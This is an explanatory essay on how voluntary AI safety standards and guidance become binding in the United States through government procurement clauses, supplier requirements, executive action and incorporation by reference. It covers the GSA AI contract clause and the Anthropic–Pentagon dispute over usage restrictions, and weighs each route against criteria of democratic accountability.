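# How voluntary AI safety norms become binding without democratic accountability

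## How to tell whether a voluntary safety norm has become binding

Many written rules about AI safety begin as voluntary norms, which are standards, guidelines, codes and promises that no law requires anyone to follow. Some stay voluntary. Others harden over time, meaning that refusing to follow them becomes unlawful or puts those who refuse at a disadvantage. A legislature can harden a norm, but so can a government buyer, an insurer, a court, an international body or a president. When one of these others does so, the public's elected representatives may never have voted on what the norm contains.

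Microsoft's terms for buying AI systems are a small example. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and no law required firms to adopt it when it came out in 2023. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) now requires every supplier of AI systems to give independent proof of good practice. A supplier can either pay an outside assessor to check it against the AI section of Microsoft's data protection requirements or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A supplier that does not finish its compliance tasks within 90 days turns from Green to Red in the purchasing system. Microsoft's staff cannot place new orders with a Red supplier for the work in question, and the supplier may also drop out of the accounts payable system.

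A supplier that depends on Microsoft's orders needs either the certificate or the assessment. No law requires this, and Microsoft alone decided it.

### Soft law, standards and company policies

Soft law is the broader term for rules and commitments that are meant to guide conduct but are not legally enforceable. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* gives AI examples written by very different groups. Governments negotiated the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, which publishes guidance on releasing models. Companies also write internal policies, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, and developers of the most capable models publish safety policies that describe which dangers they will test for and how they will respond if they find them. A company can usually rewrite such a policy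 whenever it likes. A recent example of soft law is the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026.

Technical standards are a more formal kind of soft law. They set out requirements or guidelines for a product, service, process or system, and committees of interested parties write them by consensus inside bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, strongly supports them. But its *AI governance and standards* (2025) concedes that smaller companies often do not take part in the process or do not know about it, and that some participants use the drafting to advance their own policy or trade interests. It also urges governments to write standards into their purchasing requirements, which would subject those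 smaller companies to rules they did not help write.

Two documents matter more than the rest in the American debate. One is the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. NIST released it on 26 January 2023, after a request for information, several public drafts and a number of workshops. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as "intended for voluntary use". The framework sorts the work of handling risk into four functions:

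- govern: set policies and responsibilities across the organisation
- map: work out where a system will operate and whom it could affect
- measure: test the system and track its risks
- manage: decide which risks to act on, and act

NIST divides each function of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) into categories and subcategories, but there is no pass mark or certificate. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 and is now revising the main text, so a contract that cites "the NIST AI RMF" without specifying a version may refer to different text next year.

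The other document, ISO/IEC 42001, specifies requirements for setting up, running and continually improving an "AI management system", meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation controls its AI work (ISO/IEC, 2023). The organisation has to show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, document its data and communicate with customers, and an independent auditor can verify this. Because the auditor certifies how the organisation works, a certificate is weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

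### The ordinary route to a binding rule

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) uses "hard law" for both statutes that a legislature passes and regulations or policies that the executive adopts. In the United States the two usually work together. Congress passes a statute that sets a goal and delegates the details to an agency. Under a procedure called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones before the rule binds. People harmed by the final rule can then go to court, where a judge can strike it down because the agency exceeded its authority under the statute, skipped a step or gave poor reasons. Congress can also repeal both the statute and the rule.

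All of this is slow. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, points to the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025. By September 2026 it had not had a floor vote. Such delays give people who want safety rules soon a reason to look for another way to get them.

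A voluntary norm can also become binding through guidance, which US agencies can generally issue without notice and comment because it is not supposed to bind anyone. For example, a new framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, lists sixteen areas for its examiners to consider when a bank uses AI. The wording is soft throughout ("may", "could", "illustrative"), and banks need not even define a separate risk appetite for AI. But the examiners who read the framework will also inspect the banks, so a cautious bank will probably prepare for the questions in it.

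Following Executive Order 14434, the OCC framework also uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence. This can confuse readers of federal documents from late 2026, and the change is uneven. NIST's topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but the AI Risk Management Framework keeps its old name there.

Government spending can also make a voluntary norm binding. Faveri and colleagues distinguish the government's "power of the pen", which produces mandatory rules, from its "power of the purse", which only creates incentives through purchasing, tax and grants. The distinction is clear when the incentives are small, but less clear when government purchases account for most of a company's income.

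### Why legal form is a poor guide

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates how soft or hard a rule is on three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which the rule legally binds the actors it addresses, so that legal procedures apply to what they do. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant is high on all three. Technical standards are high on precision but low on obligation and delegation, as is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which its signatories explicitly declined to make binding.

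The scale works well for classic hardening. In 1985 states signed a binding but vague convention on the ozone layer, and two years later they added the more precise Montreal Protocol. Precision rose from low to high because the states negotiated a new text.

Microsoft introduced a consequence for suppliers that ignored the standard, but the standard's text stayed the same. ISO/IEC 42001 gets the same three scores whether every large customer demands it or none does. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left effects out of their definition of legalisation, because a definition that included compliance could not be used to test whether legalisation increases compliance. That is a good reason, but it means the scores don't measure how much a norm changes behaviour. In their article's example, drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for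 a 55 limit, although the limit is far more precise.

### Four questions about refusal

To find out whether a norm binds in practice, it helps to follow someone who says no to it.

1. What does the refuser lose?
2. Who decides that?
3. Can the refuser go elsewhere?
4. Can the refuser challenge the decision?

The loss from ignoring a norm has to be compared with the cost of complying. A norm that costs a million to follow and a thousand to ignore is still effectively voluntary. The organisation that makes a norm a condition of doing business is often not the one that wrote it. Microsoft, not ISO, made ISO's standard a condition of selling to Microsoft. Suppliers find it harder to go elsewhere as other buyers copy the first one, so a norm can become binding even if neither the norm nor the original buyer's policy changes. How much protection a right to challenge gives depends on who hears the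 challenge and what they may consider. Microsoft's suppliers can ask the team that runs the programme to review how the requirements apply to them, which gives some protection against mistakes but very little against a bad requirement.

Suppose a society of radiologists publishes a guideline in which it recommends that an outside laboratory test every new version of an AI tool that reads X-rays. A small firm sells €4 million of such a tool each year, including €3.6 million to the national health service, and keeps a quarter of its sales as profit. Testing would cost €100,000 a year. The firm ignores the guideline and loses nothing, so the guideline does not bind it.

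Then the health service's purchasing office adds a line to its order form requiring suppliers to follow the guideline. Refusal now costs the firm €900,000 a year in profit and saves it €100,000. The purchasing office made this decision, not the radiologists or parliament. Private clinics would still buy the tool, but they account for only a tenth of sales. The firm can complain to a tribunal that the office misread its form, but not that the guideline is bad science. The guideline has become binding for this firm, although its wording has not changed.

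The answer depends, however, on how many hospitals add the line and on who the firm's customers are. If twenty hospitals each bought an equal share and only two added the line, the firm would lose €90,000 by refusing, but would still do slightly better than if it complied. A rival that sells only to private clinics can ignore the guideline in either case. A claim that a norm is binding should therefore specify whom it binds.

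### Six criteria of accountability

A norm can be both strongly binding and legitimate, as most statutes are. A binding norm is also democratically accountable if the public can shape, challenge and undo it through elected bodies, open procedure and courts. Ordinary lawmaking provides this accountability in six ways, and for each we can ask whether any other route to a binding norm does the same.

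| Criterion | What to ask of a norm that binds | What the ordinary US route offers |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation by an elected body | Did elected representatives attach the cost of refusal, or empower someone else to do it? | Congress passes a statute |
| Participation | Could those who must comply, and those whom the norm protects, have a say before it began to bind? | Anyone can comment on the proposed rule |
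| Publicity | Can anyone read the norm and find out who applies it? | The agency publishes the proposal and the final rule |
| Reasons | Did the decider explain the choice and answer objections? | The agency responds to significant comments |
| Review | Can an independent body overturn the norm or a decision under it? | Courts hear challenges |
| Ease of repeal | Can elected representatives undo the norm, and how fast? | Congress can repeal the statute, usually slowly |

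Due process also requires reasons and review, along with notice and a hearing, for the particular person or firm that a decision harms. A norm can become binding by a route that treats each firm fairly but gives the public no say over the rule, or by one that gives the public a say but treats some firms unfairly.

It matters whether authorisation and participation came before or after a norm became binding. NIST links its framework to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, so Congress had a part in its origin, and NIST took public comments on several drafts. But the commenters were reading a voluntary document, so a company that would have fought a mandatory version had much less reason to write in. If a buyer later makes the framework compulsory, those comments are poor evidence that anyone agreed to the requirement.

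A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, even if the order was doing some good. A requirement that has spread through thousands of private contracts can be harder to repeal, because no single person or body may be able to withdraw it.

### When hardening fails

Soft law does not move towards hard law by itself. Liu compares two American cases that began in much the same way.

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016, without a new law or order, officials reorganized federal agencies' yearly security audits around the framework's five functions. In 2017, an executive order and a memo from the White House budget office gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing the framework, and agencies with poor reports risked cuts to their technology budgets. Government contractors followed. The framework is still voluntary for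 private operators of critical infrastructure as a whole.

The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights never became law. The Obama administration published it in 2012 as a voluntary blueprint of seven rights over personal data, and the president promised to work with Congress to put them into law. A 2015 draft bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce them. Industry said the draft would slow innovation. Advocacy groups such as Consumer Watchdog said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress would sponsor the draft, and it was never formally introduced.

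Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The government controlled its own agencies' budgets and its contractors' business, but it was not Facebook's customer and did not fund Google's IT budget, so a company could ignore the privacy principles without losing government money. Two cases are too few to settle this, and a draft that angered both industry and privacy advocates might have failed however much leverage the government had. Still, the explanation fits the first of the four questions, and by its logic AI looks more like cybersecurity than privacy, because the federal government is already a major buyer of AI.

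## Government contracts that turn safety guidance into contract terms

The US government spends more on goods and services than any other customer in the world. It spent about $755 billion on contracts in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Officials can use that money to make a voluntary norm binding without a new statute, usually in five steps.

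1. An agency or a standards body publishes guidance that no supplier has to follow.
2. The White House or a department instructs its own officials to apply the guidance when they plan budgets and invite bids.
3. Contracting officers, who sign on the government's behalf, put the requirement into a contract clause. A supplier that signs and then ignores it can lose the contract, and one that lies about it can face a fraud claim for three times the government's loss.
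4. The clause obliges the main contractor to put the same terms into its subcontracts. This flow-down reaches firms that have never dealt with the government.
5. Firms with no government work at all adopt the requirement, because their customers start asking for it or because suppliers make only one version of a product.

The first three steps can depend on a single phrase. In April 2025 the White House budget office sent agencies a memorandum on how to buy AI. The law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that the memorandum's only provision on the origin of AI products was a general policy of buying American. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can buy from, then drafted a clause for sellers. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), cited the memorandum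 and made "American AI Systems" a defined contract term.

### Why contracts escape ordinary rulemaking

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which created the notice-and-comment procedure, exempts any matter relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" from it. Congress regarded these as the government's own business affairs. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), holding that the government, like a private buyer, may choose whom it deals with and on what terms. In 1969 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, recommended that Congress repeal the exemption, but Congress kept it.

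In 1984, however, Congress separately required agencies to seek public comment on certain purchasing rules, under what is now section 1707 of title 41 of the US Code. The requirement covers rules on spending appropriated money that significantly affect people outside the agency or impose significant costs on contractors. An agency must publish such a rule in the Federal Register and accept comments for at least 30 days. The rule normally can't take effect until 60 days after publication. Officials must consider the comments, but section 1707 does not expressly require them to respond. In "urgent and compelling circumstances", they can also skip the wait and take comments on a temporary rule afterwards.

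A class deviation is even faster because it lets an agency depart from its own procurement regulations for a whole class of contracts before it changes the regulations. Class deviations were designed for exceptions, but since 2025 the administration has used them to rewrite the federal purchasing rules. The Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (2025) cites guidance that agencies should issue deviations within 30 days of receiving new model text.

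GSA is doing the same with its own rulebook. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, its senior procurement executive, Koses (2026), instructed staff to follow the deviation text instead of the codified regulation. GSA plans to hold formal rulemaking with public comment later, but each deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation, and Koses set no deadline for either. GSA did not expect to publish marked-up versions of the changes, and Koses suggested that the public use AI tools to compare the old text with the new.

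### Cybersecurity went first

A cybersecurity bill died in the Senate in 2012, so in February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write what became the Cybersecurity Framework with industry instead. NIST published it in February 2014, and that December Congress gave NIST a continuing role in developing standards of this kind, but only voluntary ones. In May 2017, President Trump's order required federal agencies to use the framework, which Congress had approved only as voluntary.

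This is a fairly mild case, because agency heads already answer to the president. It is also weaker evidence for the power of federal money than it first appears, because many firms adopted the framework before any federal official required it. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations were using it by 2015, two years before the order. Many evidently found it useful or wanted something to show their customers and insurers.

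Defence contractors had less choice. The Defense Department introduced a cybersecurity clause in 2013, and from 2015 the clause required contractors to meet NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements for companies' own systems that hold sensitive government information. NIST has no power to impose these requirements on companies, but the clause made them binding on contractors, who had until the end of 2017 to comply, and on subcontractors that handled the information.

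For years, though, contractors mostly assessed their own compliance. From November 2020 they had to score their systems on a scale from −203 to 110 and upload the result. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true figure was −142, but the company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after a government subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle. In a survey of 300 defence contractors that the security firm CyberSheath commissioned in 2022, 87% had scores below 70. CyberSheath sells compliance services and so benefits from alarming figures, but contractors had little reason to understate their scores.

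The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires many contractors that hold sensitive information to be certified by an accredited outside assessor. In its rule of October 2024, the department estimated that the programme would cover about 221,000 firms and about 76,600 of them would need an outside certificate. A small firm would pay roughly $105,000 for each three-year assessment cycle, on top of the security work itself. The department began including the programme's requirements in contracts on 10 November 2025 and scheduled the wider requirement for outside certificates to begin a year later.

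Congress had called for such a framework in a 2019 statute, and the department took comments on both the programme and the contract rule. This process was much more accountable than the way most voluntary norms become binding. But it took twelve years from the first clause, and for most of that time many firms were contractually required to comply and did not.

### The GSA clause on AI

GSA's AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect seven and a half months after its first draft appeared. GSA published that draft on 6 March 2026 in the advance notice for a routine update of the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out that this was not notice-and-comment rulemaking and that suppliers had only two weeks to respond. GSA extended the deadline to 3 April. GSA (2026)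 told suppliers that it would consider their comments but would not formally respond to them.

The draft clause covered both AI that a contractor supplied to the government and AI that it used in its own work on a federal contract, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). A contractor would have had 72 hours to report a suspected security incident and would then have owed daily updates until it was resolved (Holland & Knight, 2026). The law firm Bradley (2026) warned that existing Schedule holders would have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts.

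After strong objections, GSA published a second draft in the Federal Register on 17 June. It now covered only large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and many AI agents. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) listed several concessions to industry, including protection for trade secrets and a written warning with a chance to fix problems before GSA could terminate a contract for cause. GSA held a public listening session on 14 July (Alston & Bird, 2026) and took comments until 3 August.

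The revised GSA clause drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to its treatment of open-source AI and to a requirement to follow "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, welcomed the replacement of the first draft's approach to foreign AI with risk-based screening, but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (PSC 2026). A developer that gives a model away may have no contract with the firm that uses it, so there would be nowhere to put the government's terms.

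GSA released the final clause on 28 September, the day before the Joint Commitment. The changes reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) show that the comments influenced the final text.

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI that contractors use internally | Covered some use of LLMs under federal contracts | Generally exempt if the government neither receives nor accesses the tool |
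| Political content | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Flow-down | Depended on a firm's role, such as developer or operator | Depends on whether a subcontractor handles government data |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixed performance problems | At any time |

The last change disadvantages suppliers because the government can now stop using a model without first identifying a performance problem. The government can also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, so a supplier can't know in advance every test its model must pass. However, if the government terminates a contract for cause, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order.

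Two deadlines matter most for safety. A contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The contractor also has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes its output more biased or degrades its performance. The seven-day duty should help, because developers update models often and customers may not notice. But the government may have used the weaker model for a week before it finds out, and the contractor is the first to judge whether a change is material.

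The main contractor must now pass the clause's requirements on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data for the contract. It must use its best efforts to vet them and must keep evidence that it did. It does not have to pass on the rules about foreign origin and control for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the parameters, or for other open-source components. This exemption does not cover models that are only open-weight. The clause also overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service, presumably including conflicting parts of an acceptable-use policy that a developer wrote for safety reasons.

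The second round looks respectable by the standard of section 1707, because GSA published a full draft in the Federal Register, allowed 47 days for comment and put the clause into effect 124 days after publication. But GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) presented the June notice as a way to gather feedback before a deviation, a formal rulemaking or both. The final definitions, the suspension term and much of the flow-down language first appeared in September, three weeks before officers had to start using them. A contractor can ask a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims to decide whether an officer followed the contract, but neither reviews whether GSA chose sensible terms.

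The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Officers could use it in new contracts before that date and may add it to existing ones at their discretion. GSA planned to put it into the Schedule through an update on 6 November. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reported that some earlier critics were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice. In late November the clause was still a deviation, and GSA had not announced a date for the formal rulemaking.

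A rule for every agency would have to come from the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which maintains the government-wide purchasing rules. In October, industry and legal experts urged the council to set standards for AI, but their main concern was how agencies use AI to evaluate bids (Federal News Network, *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI*, 2026).

There are early signs of the fifth step. In November the technology blogger Zava (2026) recommended in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that private buyers copy the clause's structure, so that they get notice of a model change, access to the new model and time to test it. Zava also warned them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. One blogger's advice doesn't show that private buyers are adopting the terms.

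### One supplier's arithmetic

Suppose a firm sells federal agencies $2 million a year of a document-summarising tool built on another company's LLM. After direct costs it keeps 30%, or $600,000 a year. Its federal contract has four years left. To comply with a new AI clause, it would have to spend $250,000 upfront on lawyers, testing and record-keeping, then $150,000 a year on monitoring.

Over four years, compliance costs the firm $850,000 and protects $2.4 million, so the firm signs. A smaller rival with $400,000 of federal sales a year faces the same costs, because lawyers and tests aren't much cheaper for a small supplier. It would spend $850,000 to protect $480,000, so it leaves the federal market. At these prices, the clause is worth accepting only for a firm with federal sales above about $708,000 a year.

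If the company behind the LLM refuses the flow-down terms, the first firm can switch to another model for $900,000, which brings its initial costs to $1.15 million. Each year of federal work still earns $450,000 after monitoring costs, or $1.8 million in all, so switching pays. But the government can suspend the tool at any time. If the firm sees an even chance of losing the work for good after the first year, it should expect to earn only $1.125 million, slightly less than its initial costs, and would do better to leave. Uncertainty about how officials will use their discretion can therefore drive out a supplier that would have accepted every written requirement.

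If the firm stays and a separate federal version would cost another $200,000 a year to maintain, it will probably give its private customers the federal version too.

### When the buyer removes the safety terms

A buyer can use the same steps to remove safety terms. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum that criticised "utopian idealism" about responsible AI and ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. Several developers had usage policies, a form of voluntary safety norm, that barred certain applications. A supplier that accepted the provision would have to give up any restriction on lawful uses.

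The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's refusal to drop two restrictions on the use of its AI model, Claude. The department began using a version of Claude for national security customers in March 2025 and signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million that July. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model. In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two, saying Claude was not safe or reliable enough for either purpose.

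At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026).

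The courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties and exceeded its statutory authority. She also blocked the president's ban and the order to military contractors. The government relied on a four-page memorandum for its justification, and by then its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin did not dispute that the department was free to choose another vendor.

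The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other statute. In April its *Order* (2026) left that designation in force while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military technology during an active conflict. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the department. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important operations to fail.

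On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, only one of the two designations is in effect.

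Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. The designations may be narrower than the original announcements suggested. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Justice Department conceded in the California case that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. Whether the two restrictions would have made anyone safer is disputed. Anthropic doubted Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons, while the Department of War feared that a vendor's limits could endanger troops in combat. Anthropic wrote the limits, and a cabinet secretary used the department's purchasing power to try to remove them. Congress did not vote on whether military AI should have such limits.

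### Is the state an ordinary customer?

A private hospital doesn't have to publish a draft or hold a hearing before refusing to buy from a software company whose terms it dislikes. There are good reasons to give the government similar freedom. Officials are spending taxpayers' money and should be able to specify what it buys. They often know a product's risks better than legislators do, and a comment period for every clause would leave them with outdated terms for a technology that changes every few months. No firm has a right to a federal contract, and one that dislikes the conditions can sell to someone else. Congress also controls the budget and can forbid a clause it objects to.

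Few private customers can set standard terms for thousands of suppliers at once. A business that imposes foolish conditions pays more or loses good suppliers, and its competitors benefit. A federal agency has no competitors and is funded by taxes. Suppliers of some military products can't reject its terms and sell to someone else in the country, because there is no other lawful buyer. Congress can use its power over the budget to correct a bad clause, but this is slow because both houses have to agree and the president can veto the result.

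The government also has powers that other customers lack. The hospital could cancel its order, but it could not threaten to force the software company to supply it, nor could it forbid other hospitals' suppliers to deal with the company. The legal blog Notice & Comment observed that the Defense Department used a rarely invoked statute instead of winding down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing channels.

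American courts roughly distinguish between a government acting as a buyer and one acting as a regulator. Wisconsin refused to buy from firms that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court treated this as regulation because the state was punishing conduct rather than seeking better goods. Seven years later, in the *Boston Harbor* case, the Court let a state agency impose a labour agreement on a construction project it was paying for, as a private owner might have done. Both cases concerned state conflicts with federal labour law, but the D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to a president in 1996, when it struck down an order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. Courts also blocked President Biden's 2021 requirement that federal contractors have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, and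 three appeals courts upheld such blocks. The requirement had a safety purpose, but it covered workers' health decisions far beyond what the government was buying.

By this test, the government acts mostly as a buyer in the final GSA clause, because the clause covers models that the government pays for and that handle its data. The March draft's rules for AI that contractors used in their own work were harder to defend. The Defense Department acts as a customer when it chooses a rival to Claude, but Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all business ties with Anthropic was regulation or punishment, and Lin blocked it.

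However, the test does not consider the size of a term's effect. A term limited to the product the government buys can still change an entire market if suppliers make one version for everyone, as AI developers often do. Formal rulemaking matters more for such products than for office furniture, because the terms will also affect people who never deal with the government.

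## Laws that incorporate outside standards by reference

Lawmakers can make a voluntary standard binding with a single line in a law that cites the document instead of reprinting it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Everyone the law covers is then legally required to follow the standard, whereas a purchasing clause mainly affects firms that want the government's business.

In 1970, Congress gave the Labor Department two years to turn existing consensus standards into binding safety rules without notice and comment. Private committees had written many of these standards as advice, some of it on matters as small as the shape of toilet seats. American employers became subject to the rules in 1971. A federal appeals court later refused to enforce one of them because the department had changed the standard's "should" to "shall". In 1978, the department revoked 928 provisions, many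 of them trivial.

### One edition, or whatever comes next

A static reference cites one dated edition of a standard. A dynamic reference also covers every edition that the standards body publishes later. Suppose a legislature wants suppliers to test the software that hospitals use to decide which emergency patients to treat first. A private Clinical Software Institute already publishes a suitable test, Standard T-12. The legislature could write the clause in either form:

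- Static: "A supplier shall test triage software under Standard T-12, 2026 edition."
- Dynamic: "A supplier shall test triage software under Standard T-12, as the Institute revises it from time to time."

The 2026 edition requires a test on 1,000 past cases, and in 2028 the institute raises the number to 10,000. Under the static clause, a supplier that tests on 1,000 cases still complies, and the legislature has to amend the law if it wants the stricter test. Under the dynamic clause, the same supplier breaks the law as soon as the new edition takes effect, even though no legislator has reviewed the change. If the institute had instead cut the number to 100, the dynamic clause would have automatically lowered the legal requirement too, and patients would have lost most of their protection.

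Static references keep lawmakers in control but go out of date, which is a serious drawback for AI. A supplier can even break the law by following the newest edition if it dropped a step the old one required. One compromise is to cite a single edition and let an agency adopt later ones after a short comment period.

Some American courts have been strict about laws that incorporate private standards. In 1919 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a statute that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, a private document. The court said that legislators who wanted a rule from the code to be law should copy it into a bill and pass it. Yet for more than a century, Congress has required many medicines to meet the tests of strength and purity in whichever edition of the United States Pharmacopeia is current, and a private nonprofit revises that book.

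### The American rules

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from private consensus bodies instead of writing their own. An agency can decline if using a private standard would be unlawful or impractical, but it has to explain why to the White House budget office. Under that office's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, a consensus body must have an open process, a balance of interests, due process, a way to appeal and decisions by consensus. These conditions resemble some of the protections in ordinary rulemaking, but a private organisation provides them.

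An agency with the power to regulate how companies manage their AI work would have to consider ISO/IEC 42001 before drafting a rule from scratch. Congress voted for agencies to prefer standards of this kind decades before this one was written, and it has never voted on ISO/IEC 42001 itself.

Separate rules cover publication. Since 1966, a federal statute has treated cited material as published in the Federal Register if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects and the Director of the Federal Register approves. The director's rules require the agency to identify the exact edition, summarise it and explain how people can get it. Approval does not extend to later editions, so federal regulations can contain only static references. In 2014 the director's office considered requiring free online access but decided against it. Anyone can inspect a copy for free in Washington, though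 this is of little use to people far away, such as the owners of a small firm in Alaska.

Agencies usually also have to put the citation through notice and comment, which gives the public more say than most purchasing clauses do. Commenters can ask the agency to reject the standard or omit part of it, but they can't reopen the committee's drafting. An agency that makes many exceptions also loses the advantage of a ready-made text.

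### Private parties writing law

Critics object that incorporation lets private parties write law. Voters don't elect the members of a standards committee and can't remove them, and some members work for companies the rule will govern. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let large coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

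The usual reply is that a static reference delegates very little, because the committee only proposes a finished text and a public official decides whether to make it law. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company calculates the charges that fund federal telephone and internet subsidies, but the Court found no unlawful delegation because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. The argument holds only if officials understand what they are approving and would sometimes refuse it. It fails for a dynamic reference, because nobody has seen the future text.

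In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private standards for AI on practical grounds, comparing them with regulation as it really works rather than with an ideal regulator. They argue that consensus standards bodies have better expertise than governments, respond faster and operate across borders more easily. They concede that industry can capture these bodies and that the process may have a democratic deficit, but think better procedures and government support can keep both problems manageable.

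Part of Mueller and Yoo's case depends on standards staying voluntary. They value competition between standards because it shows which practices work best. Once a law cites one standard, firms have much less reason to try the others. A firm that thinks its competitors have captured a standard can also ignore it while it is voluntary, but not after a legislature makes it compulsory.

### Law behind a paywall

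Standards bodies usually claim copyright in their standards and sell copies, so people may have to pay to read rules that bind or protect them. For example, a tenant who suspects that a builder used substandard steel needs to read the standard as much as the builder does.

Standards bodies reply that sales pay for the drafting and that businesses can afford the price. Many also let people read incorporated standards online for free, though readers often can't print or copy them. If sales stopped, taxpayers would have to fund the work, or the committees would depend more on money from the companies they write rules for. The worry is reasonable, but evidence from American courts suggests that free copies hurt sales less than the standards bodies fear.

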